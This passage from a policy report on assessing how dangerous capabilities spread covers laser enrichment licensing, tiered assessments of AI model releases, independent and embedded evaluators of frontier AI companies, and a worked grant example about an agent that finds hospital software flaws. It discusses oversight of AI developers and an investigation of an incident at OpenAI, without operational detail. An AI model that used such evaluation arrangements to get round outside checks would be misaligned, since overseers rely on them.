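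The NRC licensed that plant on 30 November 2026. WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026) puts its cost at $1.76 billion and reports that the review finished two months early. The article mentions a safety report and an environmental impact statement but no separate proliferation assessment, though one may exist. GLE has not yet made a final investment decision. It hopes to start production by the end of 2030, and the licence limits enrichment to 8%, according to Fakti's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant*.

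SILEX has not yet succeeded commercially, so nobody can yet say whether the petitioners were right about imitators. Richard Lester, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought its slow progress suggested that other countries or small groups would not find it easy to abuse. He still supported the petition, because technical advances might have made the process easier (Physics World's *US physicists call for change in nuclear licensing*).

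Ryan Snyder, a physicist who has studied the proliferation risks of laser enrichment, was less reassured. He told Grid (*Russia’s war in Ukraine is boosting laser enrichment of uranium*, 2022) that people already knew how the process worked in principle, and that going ahead with it would inevitably spread that knowledge. He saw GLE's commercial announcements more as a sign of the problem than as its cause. If he is right, a single plant may make little difference. But a profitable plant at Paducah could persuade governments that laser enrichment is worth pursuing, much as GPT-3 encouraged DeepMind to build larger language models.

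### When is a programme-level assessment enough?

The SILEX case suggests four conditions for relying on an earlier, broader assessment.

| Condition | Did the 1999 statement meet it for the Wilmington plant? |
|---|---|
| The project lies within the assessment's scope | Partly. It covered the same process, and officials knew that an American company might use it commercially |
| The assessment answers the question that the decision-maker now faces | No. It was about an agreement between two governments, while the NRC was licensing a commercial plant |
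| The facts are still current | Doubtful. After 13 years there was a new developer, a plant design and more evidence that the process worked |
| Someone examines what is peculiar to the project | Partly. The NRC examined the plant's security but declined to consider whether its success would attract imitators |

An earlier assessment that fails one condition can still be useful. The 1999 analysis of safeguards might have saved the NRC some effort, and a few extra pages on Slakey's three questions and the likely imitators could have filled the most obvious gaps. But the existence of an assessment with a suitable title does not show that all four conditions are met.

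The condition about current facts needs a deadline, because without one nobody has a particular reason to check. American environmental law has had one since 2023. An agency can rely on a programme-level environmental document for five years without reviewing it, unless important new information or circumstances arise. After that, the agency has to check that the analysis and its assumptions are still valid. Under a similar rule, the NRC would have had to re-examine the 1999 statement in 2004, eight years before it licensed the plant.

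### How tiering works

Tiering is a way of meeting the four conditions without starting again for each project. It has three steps:

1. Assessors write a broad assessment of the programme. They state what it covers, when they last checked the facts and which questions they are leaving for later.
2. Each project gets a short assessment. Its authors list the parts of the broad assessment that they rely on, confirm that those parts still apply, and analyse whatever is new or different.
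3. If they discover something that affects other projects, somebody corrects the broad assessment.

If officials had used tiering for SILEX, they could have recorded in 1999 that success might attract imitators, and that whoever proposed the first commercial plant would have to examine that possibility. The NRC could not then have treated the question as settled or as somebody else's responsibility.

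Tiering saves money once there are enough projects. Suppose a complete project-level assessment costs *f*, a programme-level assessment costs *C* and each short project-level assessment that relies on it costs *s*. For *n* projects, tiering is cheaper if

C + n·s < n·f, or n > C / (f − s).

With invented figures of $400,000 for *C*, $150,000 for *f* and $30,000 for *s*, tiering is cheaper for four or more projects. For ten projects it costs $700,000 instead of $1.5 million.

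A programme-level assessment also covers combined effects, such as the effect of publishing all seven systems from DARPA's contest. It also reduces the incentive to split a programme to avoid review.

The main disadvantage is that a mistake in the shared assessment affects every project. Suppose ten projects share an outside supplier that could leak their model weights, and any one team of assessors has a 10% chance of overlooking this. If ten teams work independently, at least one will almost certainly notice, but if a single team writes the common part for every project, there is a 10% chance that nobody will. Having a second independent team check the common part would reduce that chance to 1% and cost much less than ten complete assessments.

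The comparison overstates the advantage of ten separate teams, because in practice they would probably consult the same experts and copy from one another's reports. They might all miss the supplier for the same reason. Still, the common part deserves more careful checking than any single project's assessment, because an error in it does more damage.

### Tiering an AI company's models

An AI company releases related models often enough for tiering to be useful. The same actors are interested in most of them, and the company usually stores them on the same systems. But a model can differ from its predecessors in ways that greatly change how it spreads.

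| Subject | Assess once for the company and keep up to date | Check for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Who wants such capabilities, and what staff, money and equipment they have | Anyone who can use this model but could not use earlier ones |
| Lag | How soon others have recently matched the company's models, by skill | Whether this model is a jump beyond the previous trend |
| Security | Protection of weights, training code and staff accounts | Extra copies, new partners and exceptions to the usual rules |
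| Form of release | The company's normal practice | Whether people can download the weights |
| Access | Standard customer checks and filters | Users with special access or fewer safeguards |

Recent releases illustrate the last two rows. OpenAI usually sells access to hosted models but published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and Anthropic gave a few partners Mythos 5, a less restricted version of its public model Fable 5. An assessment based on either company's usual practice would have been wrong about some of the recipients.

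#### Three models, one forecast

A single forecast could be misleading. For example, a hypothetical company might predict in its programme-level assessment that an open-weight equivalent of each new model will appear four to ten months after release, and that extortion gangs will then need three months to start using it. The gangs should therefore have each capability seven to 13 months after release, provided that the company's safeguards keep them from using its hosted service until then.

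The company then plans three models:

- Model A is a slightly better hosted assistant. The existing forecast applies, and a page explaining why is probably enough.
- Model B is about as capable as A, but the company will publish its weights. The gangs can have it after three months, and it no longer matters how quickly rivals catch up.
- Model C is hosted but much better at hacking than anything before it. The usual lag may be too short, since AISI warned against assuming that open models would repeat a jump like Mythos Preview's on the same schedule.

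The programme-level forecast would give the wrong date for B and false confidence about C. But the descriptions of the gangs and the analysis of the company's security would be useful for all three models. So would the estimate that the gangs need three months to prepare, unless C were so easy to use that they needed less time.

The forecast would also go out of date quickly. AISI's estimates of the lag for hacking fell by two to three months between the open models of 2025 and those of 2026, so an assessor who kept using the older figures would have told defenders they had more time than they did. A rule that let assessors rely on old analysis for five years would be far too lax for AI. It would be more sensible to review the common part every three to six months, or sooner if a rival published the weights of a comparable model.

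#### Company frameworks and model reports

A company-wide framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, cannot replace a programme-level diffusion assessment. It consists mostly of rules about what the company will do when a model becomes dangerous. The company writes those rules before it knows what its future models will be like, and they cover only the dangers it chose in advance, which in Anthropic's case did not include hacking.

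Model-level reports, such as the system cards that companies publish with new models, contain the missing details about capabilities and safeguards. They are not a complete substitute either, because they mainly cover the company's own model. A reader would have to use other sources to work out how soon hospitals or gangs would have an equivalent. If every company estimated this lag separately for each model, they would repeat much of the same research, and each could choose whichever estimate suited it.

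Anthropic already has most of the structure it would need for tiering, since it publishes regular Risk Reports and separate analyses of significantly more capable models. It could add a chapter to the Risk Report on who is likely to gain new capabilities and how long that would take, then use the separate analyses to explain what was different about each new model.

However, the condition for a separate analysis would have to change. A significant increase in capability is a good reason to write one, but a less capable model can spread much further if the company publishes its weights. A company should also reassess when it changes the form of release, removes safeguards for some users or lets another organisation store a copy. Under the present condition, model B might not get a new analysis, although its release would change the gangs' access more than model A's.

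#### The cost of duplication

Critics of model-level assessments have a point about repetition. If a company released eight models a year and wrote a complete assessment for each, its staff would describe the same gangs and security measures eight times. Readers would struggle to find the few paragraphs that had changed, and staff would be tempted to copy the last assessment and change the title. The NRC's worry that licence-by-licence assessments would contain nothing new would then be justified.

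The staff time is less of a problem. Each arms control statement took nearly 250 hours in 1977. At that rate, eight complete assessments would take nearly 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person, which a frontier developer can easily spare. The developer would lose more if a release had to wait for the document, so the common part should be ready before it is needed.

Tiering can also divide the work according to who has the information, which would answer the NRC's objection about intelligence. A government could write one part for all developers, describing the hostile groups seeking AI capabilities and measuring how quickly open models catch up. Each company would add an account of its own security and a short analysis of each of its models. This would spare companies from guessing what a foreign intelligence service was planning, without requiring the government to know every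 detail of a model's design.

Some projects would still need a complete assessment. If a company that had only sold general-purpose assistants decided to build a tool for designing biological agents, its programme-level assessment would be of little help. The likely users would be different, they might need a laboratory as well as a computer, and the recent lags for language models would be a poor basis for estimating how soon anyone else could build an equivalent.

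## What procedural safeguards does an assessment need?

Someone other than the people seeking funding should help decide whether an assessment happens, what it covers and who reads it. The most useful safeguards are probably a trigger for assessment that a sponsor can't avoid by splitting a budget, written reasons whenever a funder skips the assessment, and an outside critic whom the decision-maker has to answer. Nobody seems to have tested these safeguards on assessments of how AI capabilities will spread. The evidence comes from weapons programmes, environmental law, automated decision systems and the outside evaluators whom AI companies began to admit in late 2026.

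### When assessments change decisions

An algorithmic impact assessment, written before an automated system such as hiring software is used, describes how the system might harm people. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the law professor Andrew Selbst considers what would happen if the law required companies to write them. He identifies two aims: to make developers think about harm while the design is still easy to change, and to leave a record that regulators can learn from.

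Selbst expects companies to struggle to think about impacts early, at least at first, because they want profits and fear liability. The record of an assessment can still be useful if they comply only partly. His argument rests mainly on research into how organisations behave, and there was little experience with assessments to test it against. Canada already required them, but Selbst doubted that officials always completed them, citing a news report in which the privacy commissioner said the defence department had skirted federal rules on AI.

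Stanford's review of AI grants had better results. In a survey, most respondents said the review had influenced their projects, probably because the university withheld the money until the review was complete. A self-reported survey and a news story are weak evidence, but they fit the history of the arms control statements, which officials could neglect with almost no consequences.

Whoever defines the harms also influences what an assessment finds. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) studied the history of impact assessments and concluded that evaluators construct "impacts" to identify and reduce harm. For example, if an AI company counts theft of its weights as an impact but not distillation, it can truthfully report that it has dealt with every impact even while rivals use distillation to copy its model's skills.

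### Making sure the assessment happens

A spending threshold is easy to apply, but it includes ammunition orders and excludes cheap, dangerous research. Staats suggested treating the thresholds in the arms control law as general guidelines. Officials would have some freedom to choose which programmes to analyse, but would have to report their criteria.

Illinois's new AI audits apply only to frontier AI developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A small company with a dangerous biological design tool would not have to be audited.

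A capability trigger would cover that company. It could apply to any project that aims at a listed skill, such as finding software flaws, or that is likely to pass a chosen test. This takes more work because somebody has to judge each proposal, and vague wording makes it easier for people to decide that their own project doesn't qualify. A funder can reduce both problems by requiring an assessment if either trigger applies.

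An assessment that arrives late can't influence the decision. Apollo Research makes a similar point about safety tests in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), arguing that testing only the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The simplest way to enforce a deadline is to tell the finance office not to pay until it has the assessment. That may delay payment by several weeks, though much less if the assessors work while lawyers negotiate the grant.

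#### Reasons for doing nothing

Funders will rightly skip most assessments, but they may also skip an important one without anyone noticing. A reasoned negative finding prevents this by requiring the funder to explain why a full assessment is unnecessary. The explanation has to be specific to the project, unlike the single reason officials gave for leaving out 76 weapons programmes.

The 1973 breeder reactor ruling made it easier for outsiders to challenge a finding that no impact statement was needed. Environmental Law Reporter explains that judges would ask whether the decision had a rational basis, a stricter test than whether it was arbitrary. The court also let the Scientists' Institute sue because the missing statement interfered with its work of informing the public. The group did not have to show that a reactor would harm its members.

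A private foundation could adopt a weaker version of this by publishing its negative findings and giving outsiders two weeks to object. Each finding might take a page and an hour or two of work. The main risk is that staff will copy the same page for every grant, so a reviewer should check a random sample.

### Who writes it, and who checks?

Sponsors have a reason to play down risks, as the Institute for Progress warned DARPA, so they should supply the facts and someone else should make and sign the forecasts. That person also needs skill, since ACDA's independent drafts contained little more analysis than the official statements. Some of that skill may be quick to learn. The institute cites a forecasting project in which one hour of training improved people's accuracy by about 14% over a year.

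Hiring an outside firm does not guarantee independence. Selbst warns that professional assessors would probably depend on the industry for their income and would get more work if companies found them friendly. Two American states have now passed laws addressing parts of this problem.

#### Illinois and California

From 2028, large frontier developers in Illinois must hire an independent third party each year to audit whether they comply with the state's AI safety law. The auditor must have technical expertise and must also assess the company's internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer has to provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, but can impose confidentiality rules (WSGR Data Advisor). According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*,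 the 2028 start date gives people time to build auditing expertise.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2%. A more serious limitation is that the auditor checks compliance, so a company could pass with a safety framework that ignores distillation.

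California regulates the auditors instead. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the state's two laws of September 2026 do not require any company to get an audit, although having one may reduce its legal liability. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register. Auditors can't:

- take a job if a financial, business or other interest would probably affect their judgement;
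- evaluate their own earlier work;
- assign someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months.

They must also keep their reports for at least ten years. Days later, Governor Newsom signed an order that brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing state-approved organisations inside frontier AI companies. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because national and international standards were still developing and California's rules could conflict with them. A funder can copy the rules on conflicts of interest without waiting for the registry.

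#### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consultancy, and agreed to pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published a letter opposing such commercial ties. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results.

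OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, gets six weeks from early December and accepts no payment. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, states that the laboratory's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this arrangement to contract work.

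Critics think OpenAI has broken its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

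These first assessments at OpenAI cover model behaviour and safeguards, not diffusion, and it is too early to judge their results. But their terms are useful to anyone designing an outside review of a diffusion assessment.

An earlier investigation shows why access matters. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* recounts that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

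METR and Redwood stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that fear of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected how they wrote and redacted the report. ACDA had much the same problem with the Defense Department. A reviewer should therefore have a fixed budget, a right to the relevant records, and a contract that the applicant can't cancel.

### Fixed contents, including the option to refuse

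Without minimum contents, a sponsor can write at length about a project's benefits and briefly about everything else. A diffusion assessment should at least include:

- the main actors and the routes by which each could obtain the capability;
- a range of dates for each actor, with and without the investment;
- what defenders would need before they could benefit;
- other ways to spend the money or run the project, including not proceeding;
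- evidence that would change the conclusion.

Alternatives are the easiest part of an assessment to leave out, because a sponsor has usually already chosen a plan. NTI suggests to biology funders that researchers might learn enough by removing one of a pathogen's abilities instead of making it more transmissible, or that the same money might protect more people if spent on vaccines. If nobody can reduce a critical risk, NTI advises that the work should not go ahead.

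No published results show how often these questions change a grant. Their main burden is the time needed to investigate alternatives seriously, so a funder might require only three good ones. Fixed headings can also encourage people to fill in a form without thinking, so the reviewer should be free to add a question that the headings missed.

### After the decision

An assessment needs a fixed date for its next update and a list of events that would bring that date forward. Selbst recommends that regulators learn when development naturally pauses, because a company can more easily hand over information then. Tying each update to a payment takes little effort and gives the applicant a reason to finish on time.

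The decision-maker should also have to respond to the assessment's findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if companies give them no weight in real decisions. The Illinois law requires auditors to make recommendations as well as report on compliance (DLA Piper, 2026). A funder could go further and require its board to accept or reject each recommendation in writing, with reasons. The board could still approve a project against the assessor's advice, but it would have to read the criticism first, and later readers could see which warnings it had rejected.

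Finally, somebody should compare the forecasts with what happened. The Brier score is a simple way to do this. If an assessor gives an event the probability *f*, the score is

(f − o)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a sponsor gives ten unwelcome events a 10% chance each, and five of them happen. The average score is

(5 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.41.

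Someone who had said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the sponsor's optimism is visible in the record. Ten forecasts are too few to prove that anyone is biased, and scoring works only for questions with clear answers. But scoring takes little effort, and assessors may be more careful if they know someone will score their forecasts.

### Openness and secrecy

Publishing an assessment lets outsiders find mistakes, but it can also help imitators, thieves and competitors. Reuters reports that the information AI companies consider most valuable can overlap with what people need to judge a model's risk.

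There are three main ways to handle this.

| Arrangement | What the public can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary with a confidential annex | The actors, dates, alternatives and decision | Nobody outside can tell whether the annex supports the summary |
| Reviewers with access to everything | The reviewers' conclusions | Few people are qualified, and the public has to trust them |
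| Delayed publication | Eventually, the whole assessment | Criticism arrives after the decision |

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI combines a public report with a confidential one. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the public report, while a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version. Transluce can tell the public if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and will list the access requests OpenAI refused. But it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. This would be a serious gap in a diffusion assessment, because defenders can prepare best before a capability leaves the company.

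Reviewers with access to everything can check the annex, but companies worry that they will take secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, companies have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone from evaluating two companies at once. Such a ban seems reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations could leave too few reviewers, since the same small nonprofits are in demand everywhere. Constant supervision could also discourage employees from speaking honestly.

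Delaying publication makes sense when somebody can fix the danger. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants companies to have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. But the delay needs an end date. If an open-weight equivalent could appear in four months, publishing a forecast after a year would be too late to help hospitals. A method for making a weapon, however, may still be too dangerous to publish after ten years.

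A funder could combine all three arrangements by publishing the summary before deciding, giving a reviewer the annex, and setting a date to reconsider each redaction. The reviewer would state publicly whether the annex supported the summary. This would keep security weaknesses and technical methods secret while preventing the funder from hiding an embarrassing date range by calling it sensitive.

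Who has the final say about redactions also matters. Reuters' sources said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text.

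Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, offer a better rule. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These terms still leave OpenAI with a great deal of control, but they let Apollo tell readers when OpenAI has used it.

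### An illustration: a $20 million grant

The figures in this example are invented, except for the four to ten months by which open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones. A research group asks a foundation for $20 million to build an AI agent that finds flaws in hospital software. The grant would start on 1 March 2027, and the agent would be ready 12 months later. The group wants to publish the weights immediately so that every hospital can use them.

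The foundation assesses any grant above $10 million and any grant, however small, for a tool that finds or exploits software flaws. This grant meets both conditions, and the second would have required an assessment even if the group had split it into 100 grants of $200,000.

Two outside analysts write the assessment, not the programme officer who supports the grant. The foundation pays them $150,000 and a separate reviewer $30,000, a total of 0.9% of the grant. They have eight weeks to finish the work while lawyers negotiate the contract.

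**Questions.** The analysts ask when extortion gangs could use such an agent, when hospitals could finish repairing the flaws it finds, and what would happen without the grant. They expect that:

- without the grant, another developer would have an equivalent agent between months 14 and 24;
- someone would publish an open-weight equivalent four to ten months after the first agent appears;
- gangs would need three months to start using an open-weight agent;
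- hospitals would need six months for repairs once they had the agent, according to the applicant.

**Alternatives.** The foundation could publish the weights as planned. It could keep them private and give hospitals access through a hosted service, with checks on every user. Or it could refuse the grant. The analysts assume that hospitals would then have to wait for someone else to release open weights.

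The reviewer, who used to run security for a hospital group, thinks six months is far too optimistic. Manufacturers have to approve changes to many medical devices, so repairs would take 12 months, which greatly changes the comparison.

| Option | Gangs can use an agent | Hospitals exposed if repairs take 6 months | Hospitals exposed if repairs take 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Month 15 | 3 months | 9 months |
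| Hospitals first, no release of weights | Months 19 to 25 | Not exposed | 0 to 5 months |
| Refuse the grant | Months 21 to 37 | 3 months | 9 months |

Publishing the weights and refusing the grant leave hospitals exposed for equally long, because in both cases hospitals and gangs get an agent at the same time. Refusal only delays the exposure. If no other developer were interested, refusal would look much better. The analysts also estimate a 10% chance that somebody will steal the private weights in the first year after completion, which could give gangs an agent sooner, in month 15.

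The reviewer also recommends spending the entire $20 million on repairs, using free agents that already exist.

The board approves the project but will not release the weights, and it answers both objections in writing. It accepts the longer estimate for repairs and moves $3 million of the grant to repair teams, who will start work with device manufacturers in month 6. The analysts expect this to shorten repairs from 12 months to eight, so hospitals would finish in month 20 and be exposed for at most one month, unless the weights are stolen. The board rejects the proposal to spend everything on repairs because existing agents missed two-thirds of the known flaws in a trial on hospital software.

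The board pays the rest in stages: $8 million at the start, $7 million in month 6 and $2 million when the agent is finished. Before the second payment, an outside security team has to try to steal a dummy copy of the weights. The foundation publishes the dates, the alternatives, the reviewer's objections and its replies. It keeps the security plan and the details of the trial in an annex, which the reviewer has read.

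The analysts choose 100 repaired flaws as a fixed test. They estimate a 25% chance that an open-weight model will find at least half of the flaws by month 6, and a 40% chance that one will match the new agent by month 18. The foundation will score both forecasts.

The first update is due on 1 September 2027, or sooner if an open-weight model finds 80 of the 100 flaws. In that case, the gangs might be months ahead of the forecast, and the money might do more good in repairs. The foundation keeps the $7 million until the board has received the update and responded to it.
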